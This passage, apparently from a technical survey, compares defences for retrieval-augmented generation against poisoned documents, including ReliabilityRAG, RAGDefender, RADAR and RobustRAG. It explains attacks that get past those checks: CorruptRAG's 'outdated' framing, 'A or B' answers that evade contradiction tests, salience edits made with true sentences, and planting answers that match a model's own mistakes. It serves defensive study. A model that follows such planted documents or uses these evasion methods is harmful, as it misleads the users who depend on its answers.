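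*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can tell a true update from a false one. Lai and Huang wrote a true and a false passage, matched in length and style, for each of 3,629 questions about news events. About half the events happened before the models' training data ended and half afterwards. They let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give whichever answer they believed. The table shows how often each model gave the false passage's answer, and for the later events also how often it answered correctly from a true passage.

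| Model | False answer, earlier events | False answer, later events | Correct answer from a true passage, later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

On later events, the models accepted false passages about as readily as true ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted both at the same rate. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about these events, so they had almost nothing to compare a passage with.

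For questions about earlier events, knowing the answer helped some models much more than others. Without a passage, o4-mini answered 62% of these questions correctly and GPT-4.1 Mini 60%, yet GPT-4.1 Mini accepted the false answer more than twice as often. A defence that makes the model write down what it knows first should help most with models like GPT-4.1 Mini, which can know the answer and still not use it.

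The wording of the check also matters. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told the model to check whether the passage was reliable, and then to answer from the passage or decline. On earlier events, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 74.8% of the time with this prompt, compared with 42.7% without it. Its accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. The model seems to have followed the instruction to rely on the passage more than the instruction to check it. Another prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one percentage point. This supports the idea behind Astute RAG and TrustRAG, at least for events that the models had learned about.

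### Three ways past the comparison

An attacker can most easily get past the comparison by targeting a question that the model's training didn't cover, such as one about a recent event, an obscure person or a company's internal affairs. The system must then either use the documents without this protection or give no answer.

TrustRAG can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack, as Jung and colleagues found when they tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model can have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37.2% of the questions from memory, TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. Jung and colleagues also varied how similar a cluster had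 to be before TrustRAG dropped it, but accuracy on NeoQA never exceeded 12.6%. The clustering is therefore probably not the only cause. TrustRAG also compares documents with what the model already knows, and this step may be discarding documents because the model knows nothing about the invented events. Even with these losses in accuracy, TrustRAG didn't fully protect against attacks, and CamoDocs still had an ASR of 23.3% on NeoQA.

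This drawback is hard to see on older datasets. Models have learned many of the answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so a defence can throw away good documents and still score well.

Quan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a false answer that the model already gives from memory. The *Alvin and the Chipmunks* question shows how this could happen. The model's memory and one retrieved page both pointed to Zachary Levi, and Astute RAG reached the right answer because four other pages disagreed. With fewer accurate pages, the agreement between memory and the wrong page might have decided the answer. In such an attack, the comparison does harm because the model's own mistake counts as confirmation of the planted document. Anyone who can query the same model can find out which mistakes it makes. However, the attacker can only use falsehoods that match those mistakes,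 which rules out many of the things an attacker might want the model to say.

Lastly, the document can explain the conflict away, as CorruptRAG does by presenting the genuine information as out of date. When Jung and colleagues ran CorruptRAG against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, its ASR was 30.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8.2% for PoisonedRAG, although CorruptRAG plants one document per question and PoisonedRAG planted ten. Part of the difference may come from the clustering, which can't do much about a single document. But a single document with injected instructions reached only 7.9%, so the document's content seems to matter as well. GPT-5.4-mini was also vulnerable to CorruptRAG, with an ASR of 19.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the attacker's answer only 3.5% of the time.

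An explanation of this kind is more believable for some facts than for others. A report that a company has a new chief executive could well be true, but a person's birthplace doesn't change, so a document that contradicts a well-known one has to claim that everybody was wrong before. Conflict with the model's memory is therefore better evidence of poisoning for fixed, well-known facts than for facts that change. A defence could trust memory more on questions about fixed, well-known facts, but retrieval is least necessary for those questions.

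## ReliabilityRAG and RAGDefender: comparing documents with each other

A model that has never learned the answer to a question can't check a document against its own knowledge, but it may be able to check it against the other retrieved documents. If four pages name one chief executive and a fifth names another, a system can notice the disagreement without knowing anything about the company. Such checks depend on who wrote the other retrieved documents rather than on what the model knows.

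Two defences from 2025 compare retrieved documents with each other. ReliabilityRAG treats agreement as a sign that the documents are legitimate, while RAGDefender treats close similarity as a sign that an attacker wrote them.

### How ReliabilityRAG chooses documents

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) designed *ReliabilityRAG* for search engines that write answers from web results. Search companies have spent two decades fighting people who try to push pages up the rankings, so it is usually harder for an attacker to plant a page at the top than near the bottom. ReliabilityRAG therefore uses a page's rank as evidence of its reliability.

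The language model first answers the question once per document, using only that document. If the document contains nothing relevant, the model outputs "I don't know" and the system drops the document. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares every pair of answers. It estimates whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the estimated probability of contradiction is above 0.5, the system records the pair as contradictory.

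The system now has a graph, with a point for each document and a line between each contradictory pair. It looks for the largest group of documents with no line between any two of them, called a maximum independent set. If several groups tie for largest, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The model then writes the final answer from that group alone.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five documents, two of them corrupted, where the largest consistent groups are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The example answers below, invented for the earlier question about when a railway station opened, produce the same two groups. Documents 4 and 5 are planted.

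| Rank | Answer from this document alone | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the 1880s | 4 |
| 2 | in the 1880s | 4 |
| 3 | 1887 | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 1931 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 5 | 1882 | 3 and 4 |

Document 4 contradicts all the others, so it can't share a group with any of them. Documents 3 and 5 are each compatible with the vague answers from documents 1 and 2, but not with each other. This leaves two groups of three, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, and the system chooses the first because document 3 ranks above document 5. The model answers 1887, which is correct. If the false date had been at rank 3 and the true one at rank 5, the same rule would have kept the false date.

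The number of possible groups doubles with each document, but 20 documents give only about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Answering from each document separately takes longer. With ten documents and Mistral 7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

### Where the protection comes from

The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, with GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved documents. The attack replaced one of the ten with a false document. Shen and colleagues used 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

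| System | No attack | False document at rank 1 | False document at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 37% | 57% |
| Astute RAG | 60% | 39% | 54% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The attack did less damage on Natural Questions, where a false document at rank 1 lowered the accuracy of ordinary RAG from 66.6% to 58.6%. ReliabilityRAG scored 64.2% under the same attack.

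One of the control experiments suggests that the contradiction test accounts for only part of these results. Shen and colleagues reversed the NLI model's verdicts at random to test how well the defence would cope with a bad NLI model. When they reversed each verdict with a probability of 50%, the verdicts carried no information about the documents. The results below are for Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, with prompt injection in one of ten documents.

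| System | Planted document at rank 1 | Planted document at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49% | 12% |
| ReliabilityRAG with random verdicts | 55% | 51% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 68% | 60% |

When the planted document was at rank 10, most of the improvement remained even without a working contradiction test. This remaining improvement probably came from the other parts of the method, which drop irrelevant documents, pass fewer documents to the model and favour high ranks. About two thirds of the improvement depended on the contradiction test when the planted document was at rank 1, where favouring high ranks helps the attacker.

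### Sampling from a large retrieved set

Fifty documents can form about 10^15 groups, too many to check, so Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two documents each. The model answers from each sample, and the system runs the contradiction test and the search on those 20 answers.

Higher-ranked documents are more likely to enter a sample. In the experiments, each rank had 90% of the weight of the rank above it, so the first of 50 documents had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. If the planted documents together hold a share η of the weight, a sample of two contains no planted document with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1 this is 0.81, and the chance that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is at most

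exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. A planted document gains weight when the system drops irrelevant documents around it, so its real share can be higher than its rank suggests.

Sampling makes the defence very sensitive to the planted document's rank. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was roughly 22% when the planted document was at rank 1 and 1% when it was at rank 50. At rank 1, Astute RAG and RobustRAG, which counts votes across separate answers, both had a lower attack success rate than this defence.

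### What the theorem guarantees

If the NLI model makes no errors and most of the documents are honest, ReliabilityRAG always rejects the planted documents. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent group containing more than half of the set. A planted document contradicts every honest one, so any consistent group that includes it contains only planted documents and must be smaller.

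Real NLI models make mistakes, and Theorem 1 in the paper allows for them. Let k be the number of documents and m the number of honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that the attacker corrupts at most a fifth of the documents, and that for some small constants μ (between 0 and ½) and δ (between 0 and 1)

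ε₁ < μ/m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e ≈ 2.718. Under these conditions, once k is large enough, the chance that the chosen group contains a planted document shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With ten documents, two planted and eight honest, the false-contradiction rate ε₁ must be below 0.5/8 = 6.25% even when μ is close to its upper limit of ½. At that point, the miss rate ε₂ must stay below about 14%. A smaller μ allows a miss rate of up to about 32%, but only as the permitted ε₁ approaches zero.

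The limit on ε₁ also tightens as the retrieved set grows, from 3.1% for 16 honest documents to 1.25% for 40. Eight honest documents form 28 pairs and 40 form 780, so there are many more chances for a false contradiction to split the honest group. Under the theorem, more documents give more protection only if the NLI model also makes fewer mistakes.

Shen and colleagues' NLI model has an error rate of about 9% on MNLI, a standard test of sentence pairs, and about 30% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult one. The 9% is above the 6.25% limit on ε₁, but the two aren't directly comparable. The MNLI error rate includes every confusion among three labels on general sentences, while ε₁ includes only false contradictions between honest answers to the same question. Depending on the questions, ε₁ could be well below 9% or above it. Two answers of "1887" are easy to compare, but "1887" and "1889, when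 passenger services began" are harder.

The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't settle what happens with only ten documents. For small sets, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting, with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones. The chance that a planted document entered a largest group stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

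Both the proof and the simulation treat the NLI model's errors as independent, which is a generous assumption when an attacker chooses the text. Suppose the model misses 30% of contradictions and one planted answer is compared with eight honest ones. If the errors are independent, the model misses all eight contradictions with probability 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000. But the eight honest answers say much the same thing, so wording that makes the model miss one contradiction will probably make it miss the rest. If the errors always occur together, the probability of missing all eight is 30%.

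### An attack written to pass the contradiction test

Shen and colleagues tried to exploit this weakness themselves. They noticed that the NLI model rarely finds a contradiction between a correct answer A and the answer "A or B", where B is false. They adapted their prompt injection so that the planted document led the model to give both answers, which the judge would still mark as wrong. They tested the attack on Mistral 7B with RealtimeQA, using 50 documents and the sampling version of the defence, and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell gives the figure for the original attack, then the adapted one.

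| Rank of planted document | Planted document among those selected | Accuracy, ReliabilityRAG | Accuracy, ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% → 72.4% | 55.2% → 57.8% | 38.8% → 39.0% |
| 25 | 12.3% → 12.6% | 69.0% → 70.6% | 21.2% → 28.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% → 0.8% | 71.8% → 71.2% | 9.2% → 33.4% |

At rank 1, the adapted document passed the check more often, but accuracy didn't fall. When the model was given "A or B" alongside honest documents that supported A, it often answered A. The adapted attack was also weaker at the two lower ranks against ordinary RAG, which has no check.

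The best argument for consistency checks is that they measure something close to the damage itself, so few texts can both pass the check and do the damage. An attacker can make a false document sound careful, or vary its wording, and still push the same false answer. But to pass a contradiction test, the attacker has to change the answer itself, and an answer that no longer contradicts the truth usually does little to mislead anyone. Prompt warnings and clustering filters lack this advantage.

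However, the experiment is a limited test of the argument, because it covers one attack on one small, old model and reports accuracy rather than attack success rate. The adapted document passed noticeably more often than the original only at rank 1, where it harmed ordinary RAG just as much. It was most clearly less harmful than the original at rank 50, where the system almost never selected either version.

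*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a related defence, using a DeepSeek model, and also reported the ASR. With ten documents and the planted one at rank 1, the ASR was 11% for the original attack and 10% for the adapted one. With 50 documents, the adapted attack raised the ASR from 5% to 8%, and accuracy stayed at 72%. These small changes support Shen and colleagues' result, though both groups tested only this way of hiding a contradiction.

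ReliabilityRAG also has a weakness that this attack doesn't exploit. The NLI model compares the answers that the language model gives after reading each document alone, but the language model produces the final answer after reading the selected documents together. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a document could appear harmless on its own but have a different effect when read with others. They consider such an attack less practical because the planted content must eventually differ from the honest content. But that difference might appear only in the final step, after the contradiction test has finished.

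### Misleading with true statements

An attacker doesn't always need to contradict anything. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that add no false claims or instructions. (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, who designed TrustRAG, are a different group.) The targets are agents that answer a question through a series of searches, each based on the results of the previous one. The attacker edits a page so that the wrong name stands out when the agent chooses what to look up next.

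In one of their examples, the question is which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, an anticoagulant. The correct answer is idarucizumab. The attacker adds a true sentence that links Pradaxa to warfarin, another anticoagulant, and highlights the true statement that vitamin K reverses warfarin. The fact about idarucizumab remains further down the page. The agent follows the connection to warfarin and answers "vitamin K".

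The main test used an agent based on GPT-5.1, which answered all 144 questions correctly before the attack. The edits changed 8.4% of a document on average. In 120 cases (83.3%), the agent's first mistake after reading an edited page was to pursue a wrong name, and in 75 cases (52.1%) that name was the one the attacker had chosen. The final answer changed in 91 cases (63.2%). The headline success rate is the 83.3%, which counts mistakes made during the search, so it isn't comparable with the ASR figures elsewhere in this report.

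These results assume that the agent retrieves the edited page. With an ordinary retriever that fetched three documents, the rate of wrong turns was still 75.0%. The attack also needs a plausible wrong name on the page. It succeeded in 95.8% of cases when the wrong name had the same kind of role as the right one, and in 68.8% when the roles were distant.

Checking whether the retrieved text supported the agent's claims made almost no difference, leaving the rate at 83.0%. Running the agent several times and taking a majority vote left it at 75.7%, because the agent tended to make the same mistake each time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues' own defence, which shuffles sentences, strips formatting and tones down emphatic wording, worked best. It cut the rate to 15.3%, or 23.6% against attackers who knew how it worked, but lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no attack.

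They didn't test ReliabilityRAG or RAGDefender. RAGDefender probably wouldn't remove a single edited page that isn't unusually similar to the others. It's harder to predict whether ReliabilityRAG would, since it compares the answers a model draws from documents, not the documents themselves. If the model answered "idarucizumab" from three other pages and "vitamin K" from the edited one, the system could detect the contradiction and drop the edited page. But in a chain of searches, often only one page covers a given step. Given one page at a time, the model would answer "I don't know" to the full question for most pages, so the contradiction test would have nothing to compare.

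### RAGDefender: similarity as a sign of attack

RAGDefender, the defence proposed in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), removes the documents that are most alike. Like TrustRAG's clustering, it relies on the observation that planted documents for one question tend to be very similar. On MS-MARCO, Kim, Lee and Koo measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between legitimate ones. RAGDefender makes no calls to a language model and runs on an ordinary processor in under a second.

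RAGDefender first estimates the number of planted documents, N. For questions that a single passage can answer, it sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by meaning and finds the five most distinctive words in the whole set. If more than half of the documents contain at least three of those words, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes that the smaller one is. N is the size of the cluster it picks. For questions that combine several facts, N is the number of documents whose mean and median similarity to the rest are both unusually high.

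The system lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of documents, or one pair if N is 1, and adds up the squared similarities for each document on the list. It then removes the N documents with the highest totals. With 20 planted documents and a correct estimate, the list has 190 pairs, the number of pairs that 20 documents form. If the planted documents are more similar to each other than to anything else, they fill the list and the system removes them all.

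RAGDefender works even when the attacker supplies most of the documents. On Natural Questions, with 20 planted *PoisonedRAG* passages and five honest ones, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 3% and an accuracy of 73%. RAGDefender caught 94% of the planted passages and estimated their number at 21.4 on average. If the 94% is the share of planted passages removed, it must also have removed between two and three of the five honest ones on average. That did little harm because only one of the five contained the answer.

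Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. On MS-MARCO, with twice as many planted passages as honest ones, attackers who made the planted passages less alike had an ASR of 97% without the defence and 15% with it. With the defence, replacing words with synonyms gave 12% and paraphrasing gave 8%. When attackers planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different wrong answer, the ASR on Natural Questions was 18%. These are good results, but Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work and have no proof that planted passages must cluster.

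The results also vary with the RAG system being defended. With six planted passages for every honest one, RAGDefender lowered the average ASR from 64% to 13% in a system based on Self-RAG, but only from 90% to 62% in BlendedRAG. Kim and colleagues report that performance can become inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages.

### One planted document, or most of them

The two defences fail in nearly opposite situations, as their rules would suggest.

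| | One planted document | Planted documents in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | Usually removes it if at least two honest documents give the right answer | Keeps the planted documents and removes the honest ones, if the planted ones agree |
| RAGDefender | May keep it and remove an honest document | Usually removes the planted documents if they are similar |

A single planted document has no near-copies. RAGDefender's clusters always contain at least one document each, so for questions that one passage can answer, N is never zero and the system always removes at least one document. If N is 1, it looks only at the most similar pair and removes one of the two. When two honest news sites carry the same agency report, their pages may well be the most similar pair, in which case RAGDefender removes one of them and keeps the planted page. If all five retrieved documents are honest,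 removing at least one means a false positive rate of at least 20%. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found almost no loss of accuracy without an attack, probably because most of the passages in their tests were irrelevant.

The RAGDefender paper's one test with a single planted passage used HotpotQA and Vicuna 7B. The attack success rate was 20%, the same as with equal numbers of planted and honest passages. RAGDefender is therefore of some use against a single planted passage, even though it can't use its basic signal, the similarity between planted passages.

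ReliabilityRAG can discard accurate documents when planted ones outnumber them. Suppose that six of ten documents are planted and all give the same false answer, while the other four give the true one. The largest consistent group is the six planted documents, so the system discards the other four. An ordinary RAG system would at least have shown those four to the model. A more accurate NLI model makes ReliabilityRAG more likely to discard them, because it separates the two groups more cleanly.

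An attacker may need far fewer than six documents, because ReliabilityRAG drops every document that doesn't answer the question and takes the majority of the rest. In Shen and colleagues' search results, an average of 26% of the documents contained the correct answer for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three out of ten. Three planted documents among the ten could match or outnumber them.

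Shen and colleagues' tests with several planted documents don't cover this case. The researchers first replaced every document that lacked the correct answer with a reworded copy of one that had it, so that irrelevant documents wouldn't confuse the results. With four of ten documents planted on RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG was around 52% accurate. The real search results would have given it fewer documents containing the correct answer.

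The problem is greatest for obscure questions. Thousands of pages give the capital of France, and an attacker can't outnumber them in a search engine's top ten. But only one page, or none, may discuss a small manufacturer's safety record. Anyone who publishes three pages on the subject then supplies most of the evidence and faces no strong competition for a place in the results. If there is one honest page and one planted page, ReliabilityRAG has two groups of one document each and keeps whichever ranks higher. If there is no honest page, comparing documents can't recover the truth.

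RAGDefender can still work when the attacker supplies most of the documents, but it needs at least one genuine document with the answer, and its protection weakens as the proportion of planted documents grows. On HotpotQA with LLaMA 7B, the attack success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of planted and genuine passages to 82% with 100 times as many planted ones. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary monitoring would detect an attack of that size. That seems likely for a single question in a company database, but less likely on the open web, where nobody monitors the whole collection.

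An attacker who wants to pass both checks needs several documents that give the same answer in dissimilar texts. CamoDocs produces roughly this. Attacks using less similar passages succeeded 15% of the time against RAGDefender, which suggests that such an attack isn't easy, but unlike CamoDocs, those attacks didn't mix in true material.

A defender could run both checks, removing near-copies before looking for contradictions. This would stop some attacks that flood the results with similar pages and still catch many single false documents. But it would also remove legitimate pages that resemble each other, and on an obscure question the contradiction test can't prevent this.

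### Remembering earlier answers

Because search results change over time, a system that has answered a question before can also compare the new documents with its previous answer. An attacker who floods the current results has no control over the documents that supported that earlier answer.

RADAR, the 2026 defence mentioned above, does this. Like ReliabilityRAG, it has the model answer from each document and compares the answers with an NLI model. It then divides the documents into a kept group and a dropped group in a way that minimises a total cost:

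cost = sum of S over dropped documents + sum of F over kept documents + sum of M over separated pairs

S is high for a document that ranks well and whose answer has wide support. F is high for a document that contradicts well-supported answers. M measures how strongly two answers support each other, so separating two documents that agree adds a large penalty. Min-cut, a standard method, always finds the division with the lowest total penalty, without checking every group.

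The previous answer enters this calculation as if it were another document. Let π be how well it agreed with the documents of its own time, and L how well it agrees with the new ones. RADAR's belief that the old answer is still right is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

With π = 0.8 and L = 0.3, the belief is 0.63, so RADAR can keep a well-supported answer even when most documents in a batch don't support it. If L falls to 0.1, the belief drops to 0.31. A similar formula tracks the evidence that the old answer is wrong. RADAR can therefore accept a new chief executive once enough pages report the change, though it cannot at first distinguish a real change from a large attack.

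Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 500 questions whose answers change over time, with 50 web pages per date. With a false document at rank 1, RADAR had an ASR of 17.5% and an accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 27.5% and 53.9% for ReliabilityRAG. With the false document at rank 50, the ASR was similar, at 6.0% for RADAR and 5.3% for ReliabilityRAG. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ReliabilityRAG. It has no memory, so Chen, Lyu and colleagues added each new batch of documents to all the earlier ones, which left outdated pages in the set. On the unchanging RealtimeQA questions, with ten documents and a false one at rank 1, both defences had an accuracy of 70%, and the ASR was 11% for RADAR and 14% for ReliabilityRAG.

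The memory also helps an attacker whose planted pages determine the first answer, because RADAR carries that answer forward as evidence that honest pages appearing later must outweigh. For a new question, RADAR has no previous answer and can only compare the retrieved documents with each other.

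## RobustRAG: answering from each document separately and counting votes

All the checks described so far try to tell poisoned documents from honest ones, so an attacker can try to write a document that passes. RobustRAG instead limits how much any one document can change the answer, whatever that document contains. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the method isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. ReliabilityRAG, a later defence, kept the isolation step and replaced the vote with its search for contradictions.

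RobustRAG splits the k retrieved documents into groups, by default one document per group, and the model answers the question from each group separately. A planted document can therefore affect only its own group's answer. In an ordinary RAG system, all the documents share a prompt, so a planted document can discredit the others, as in the CorruptRAG attack. After collecting the separate answers, RobustRAG has to combine them in a way that limits the influence of any answer based on a planted document.

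### A vote over ten documents

Combining answers is easiest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents, none from an attacker. Six produce votes for the correct answer, and two contain mistakes and produce votes for the same wrong answer. The model abstains on the other two because they don't address the question. An attacker who controls one document can do the most damage by turning a correct vote into a vote for the runner-up.

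| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One correct vote replaced | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two correct votes replaced | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With one document replaced, the correct answer still wins by 5 to 3. The wording of the planted document makes no difference, because each document has only one vote. With two replaced, the vote is tied and the guarantee no longer holds. Each replacement can cut the lead by two votes, so a lead of L is safe against k' replacements only if L > 2k'.

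Xiang and colleagues mostly study a weaker attacker, who can add documents but can't choose which honest ones they displace. In a system that keeps the top k documents, k' planted ones push out the k' lowest-ranked. The correct answer is safe if it leads by more than k' votes among the k − k' honest documents that remain. In the ten-document example, if the two abstaining documents rank lowest, two planted documents displace them and the correct answer still wins 6 to 4.

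### What the certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about one question. Let M(r, a) be the score of a response r when the correct answer is a. For short answers, the score is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A question has a certificate of τ if

M(r', a) ≥ τ for every response r' that the system could give after an attacker plants up to k' documents

If a question is certified with τ = 1 and the attacker controls at most k' documents, the system answers correctly whatever the attacker writes. Against the earlier checks, an attacker looked for a text that passed the check and still produced the wrong answer. Here no such text exists, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model's weights and the exact question. To change the answer, the attacker has to plant more than k' documents, which takes no skill at imitation.

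The limit k' is an assumption about retrieval that RobustRAG does not enforce. In the original *PoisonedRAG* experiment, planted texts made up nearly the whole retrieved set, far exceeding this limit. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small k' is realistic for web search, where an attacker can't easily take over most of the top results. As with ReliabilityRAG, this argument is less convincing for obscure questions.

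Users also can't rely on a certificate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because computing one requires the correct answer and a set of documents known to be clean, which a system in use doesn't have. Certification measures the defence on test questions. It gives a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit, including future ones, at least on those questions and with a model that always picks its most likely next word.

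### Combining answers in free text

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so a plain vote would count "1887" and "The station opened in 1887" separately, even though they are the same answer. Xiang and colleagues use two algorithms to avoid this.

The keyword algorithm extracts the distinct keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. The system keeps the frequent words, sorts them alphabetically and has the model answer the question from this list, without any documents. A word stays on the list if its count reaches

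μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". In the main short-answer tests, α was 0.2 and β was 3, so with ten answers a word had to appear in two of them.

To certify a question, the researchers work out every list that an attacker could produce. Suppose one document is planted, a word must appear in at least two answers to stay on the list, and the honest answers contain "1887" five times and "1889" and "August" once each. "1887" is always on the list. The attacker's own date, 1931, never is, because only the answer from the planted document can contain it. But the attacker can add "1889", "August" or both by repeating them, so an attacker who can't introduce a new falsehood may still be able to promote a mistake that an honest page has already made. That makes four possible lists, and the question is certified if the model answers 1887 from all of them.

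The protection weakens when few documents answer the question. With α at 0.2 and five answers, the threshold falls to one, so a word from a single planted document can get on the list. The result then depends on how the model chooses among the listed words.

The decoding algorithm works on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each group of documents, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. The system picks the token with the highest total if it leads the second-highest by more than a threshold η. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would have chosen with no documents.

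No probability can exceed 1, so a planted document can change the gap between two totals by at most 1. If A and B are the two highest totals from the honest groups, the leading token is certain to be chosen when

A − B > η + k'

With totals of 5.2 and 1.4, η = 0 and one planted document, the gap of 3.8 is greater than 1. The gap has to be large enough at every step, so one narrow gap can leave a short answer without a certificate. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues raised η to as much as 4. If η is at least k', an attacker can never insert a token of their choice. They can only influence whether the system uses the leading token or the one the model would have chosen without documents.

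### Certified and measured results

These results date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions per question set and fetched ten passages for each question with Google Search. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 7B, and the certificates cover attacks that plant one document.

| Questions and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
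|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, votes | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

RobustRAG certified most of its correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but only about half to two thirds of its correct free-text answers, because an attacker has more ways to interfere with free text and the proof must cover all of them. Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero because one document can determine the whole answer.

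Against actual attacks, RobustRAG was much more accurate than its certified minimum. With one *PoisonedRAG* text among ten RealtimeQA passages, switching from ordinary RAG to the keyword algorithm raised Llama 2's accuracy from 9% to 64% and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 76% to 11%. The keyword algorithm was also 64% accurate without an attack, although its certified accuracy was only 34%. A better attack might bring accuracy down towards 34%, or the proof may underestimate the defense, and an experiment with one attack can't show which is true.

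Certified accuracy falls when the attacker can replace any document instead of only displacing the lowest-ranked ones. With Mistral 7B, it fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA using keywords, and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions using decoding. It also falls as the number of planted documents rises. On the multiple-choice questions it was still above 50% with three planted among ten, but on the free-text RealtimeQA questions it reached zero with five.

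### What isolation costs

RobustRAG needs one model call per group, and the keyword algorithm needs another for the final answer. Each call covers less text than an ordinary RAG prompt, so ten calls don't take ten times as long. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as those of ordinary RAG. The decoding algorithm also needs the model's token probabilities at every step, which made it too expensive to run on GPT-3.5 through a commercial interface.

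Without an attack, RobustRAG loses little accuracy in the table but more in other tests. GPT-3.5 with keywords fell from 65.4% to 56.4% on RealtimeQA. Another model rated Mistral's short biographies 78.4 out of 100 without the defense, 64.8 with keywords, and 71.2 with the less strict version of decoding. Keywords suit short answers better than paragraphs because much of the information in a paragraph lies in how the words fit together.

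Larger groups give the model more text to use for each answer. Putting three documents in each group removed a seven-point loss that Mistral had shown with decoding. But ten documents then make only four groups, and two planted documents in different groups corrupt half of them. Putting all ten documents in one group makes the system ordinary RAG.

Questions that need facts from several documents are a more basic problem for RobustRAG, as they are for ReliabilityRAG. For example, a user might ask when the railway station in an architect's home town opened, but one document names the town and another gives the opening date. The model outputs "I don't know" for each document separately, so RobustRAG has no answers to count. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones that RobustRAG could answer in turn.

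### Voting against a newer attack

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested voting outside the conditions of a certificate. For each question, Qian planted one fluent document that was tailored to the retriever and had a false claim blended into its style. Llama 2 7B answered 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the false claim. In Qian's defence, a simpler method inspired by RobustRAG, the model answered from each document alone, and the system grouped similar answers and chose the largest group.

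| Defence | ASR | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 documents | 57.5% | 1× |
| Separate answers and a vote, 5 documents | 38.2% | 5× |
| Separate answers and a vote, 10 documents | 31.4% | 10× |
| Vote plus two retrieval defences, 5 documents | 25.6% | 6× |
| Vote plus two retrieval defences, 10 documents | 21.3% | 11× |

An attack success rate of 38.2% is surprisingly high for an attacker with one vote in five. The retriever placed the planted document in the top five for 76.8% of questions, so the attack succeeded on about half of the questions where it had a vote. A single vote can win or tie only if no other answer gets two. Many questions probably had only one genuine passage with the answer, as in RAGDefender's tests on the same dataset.

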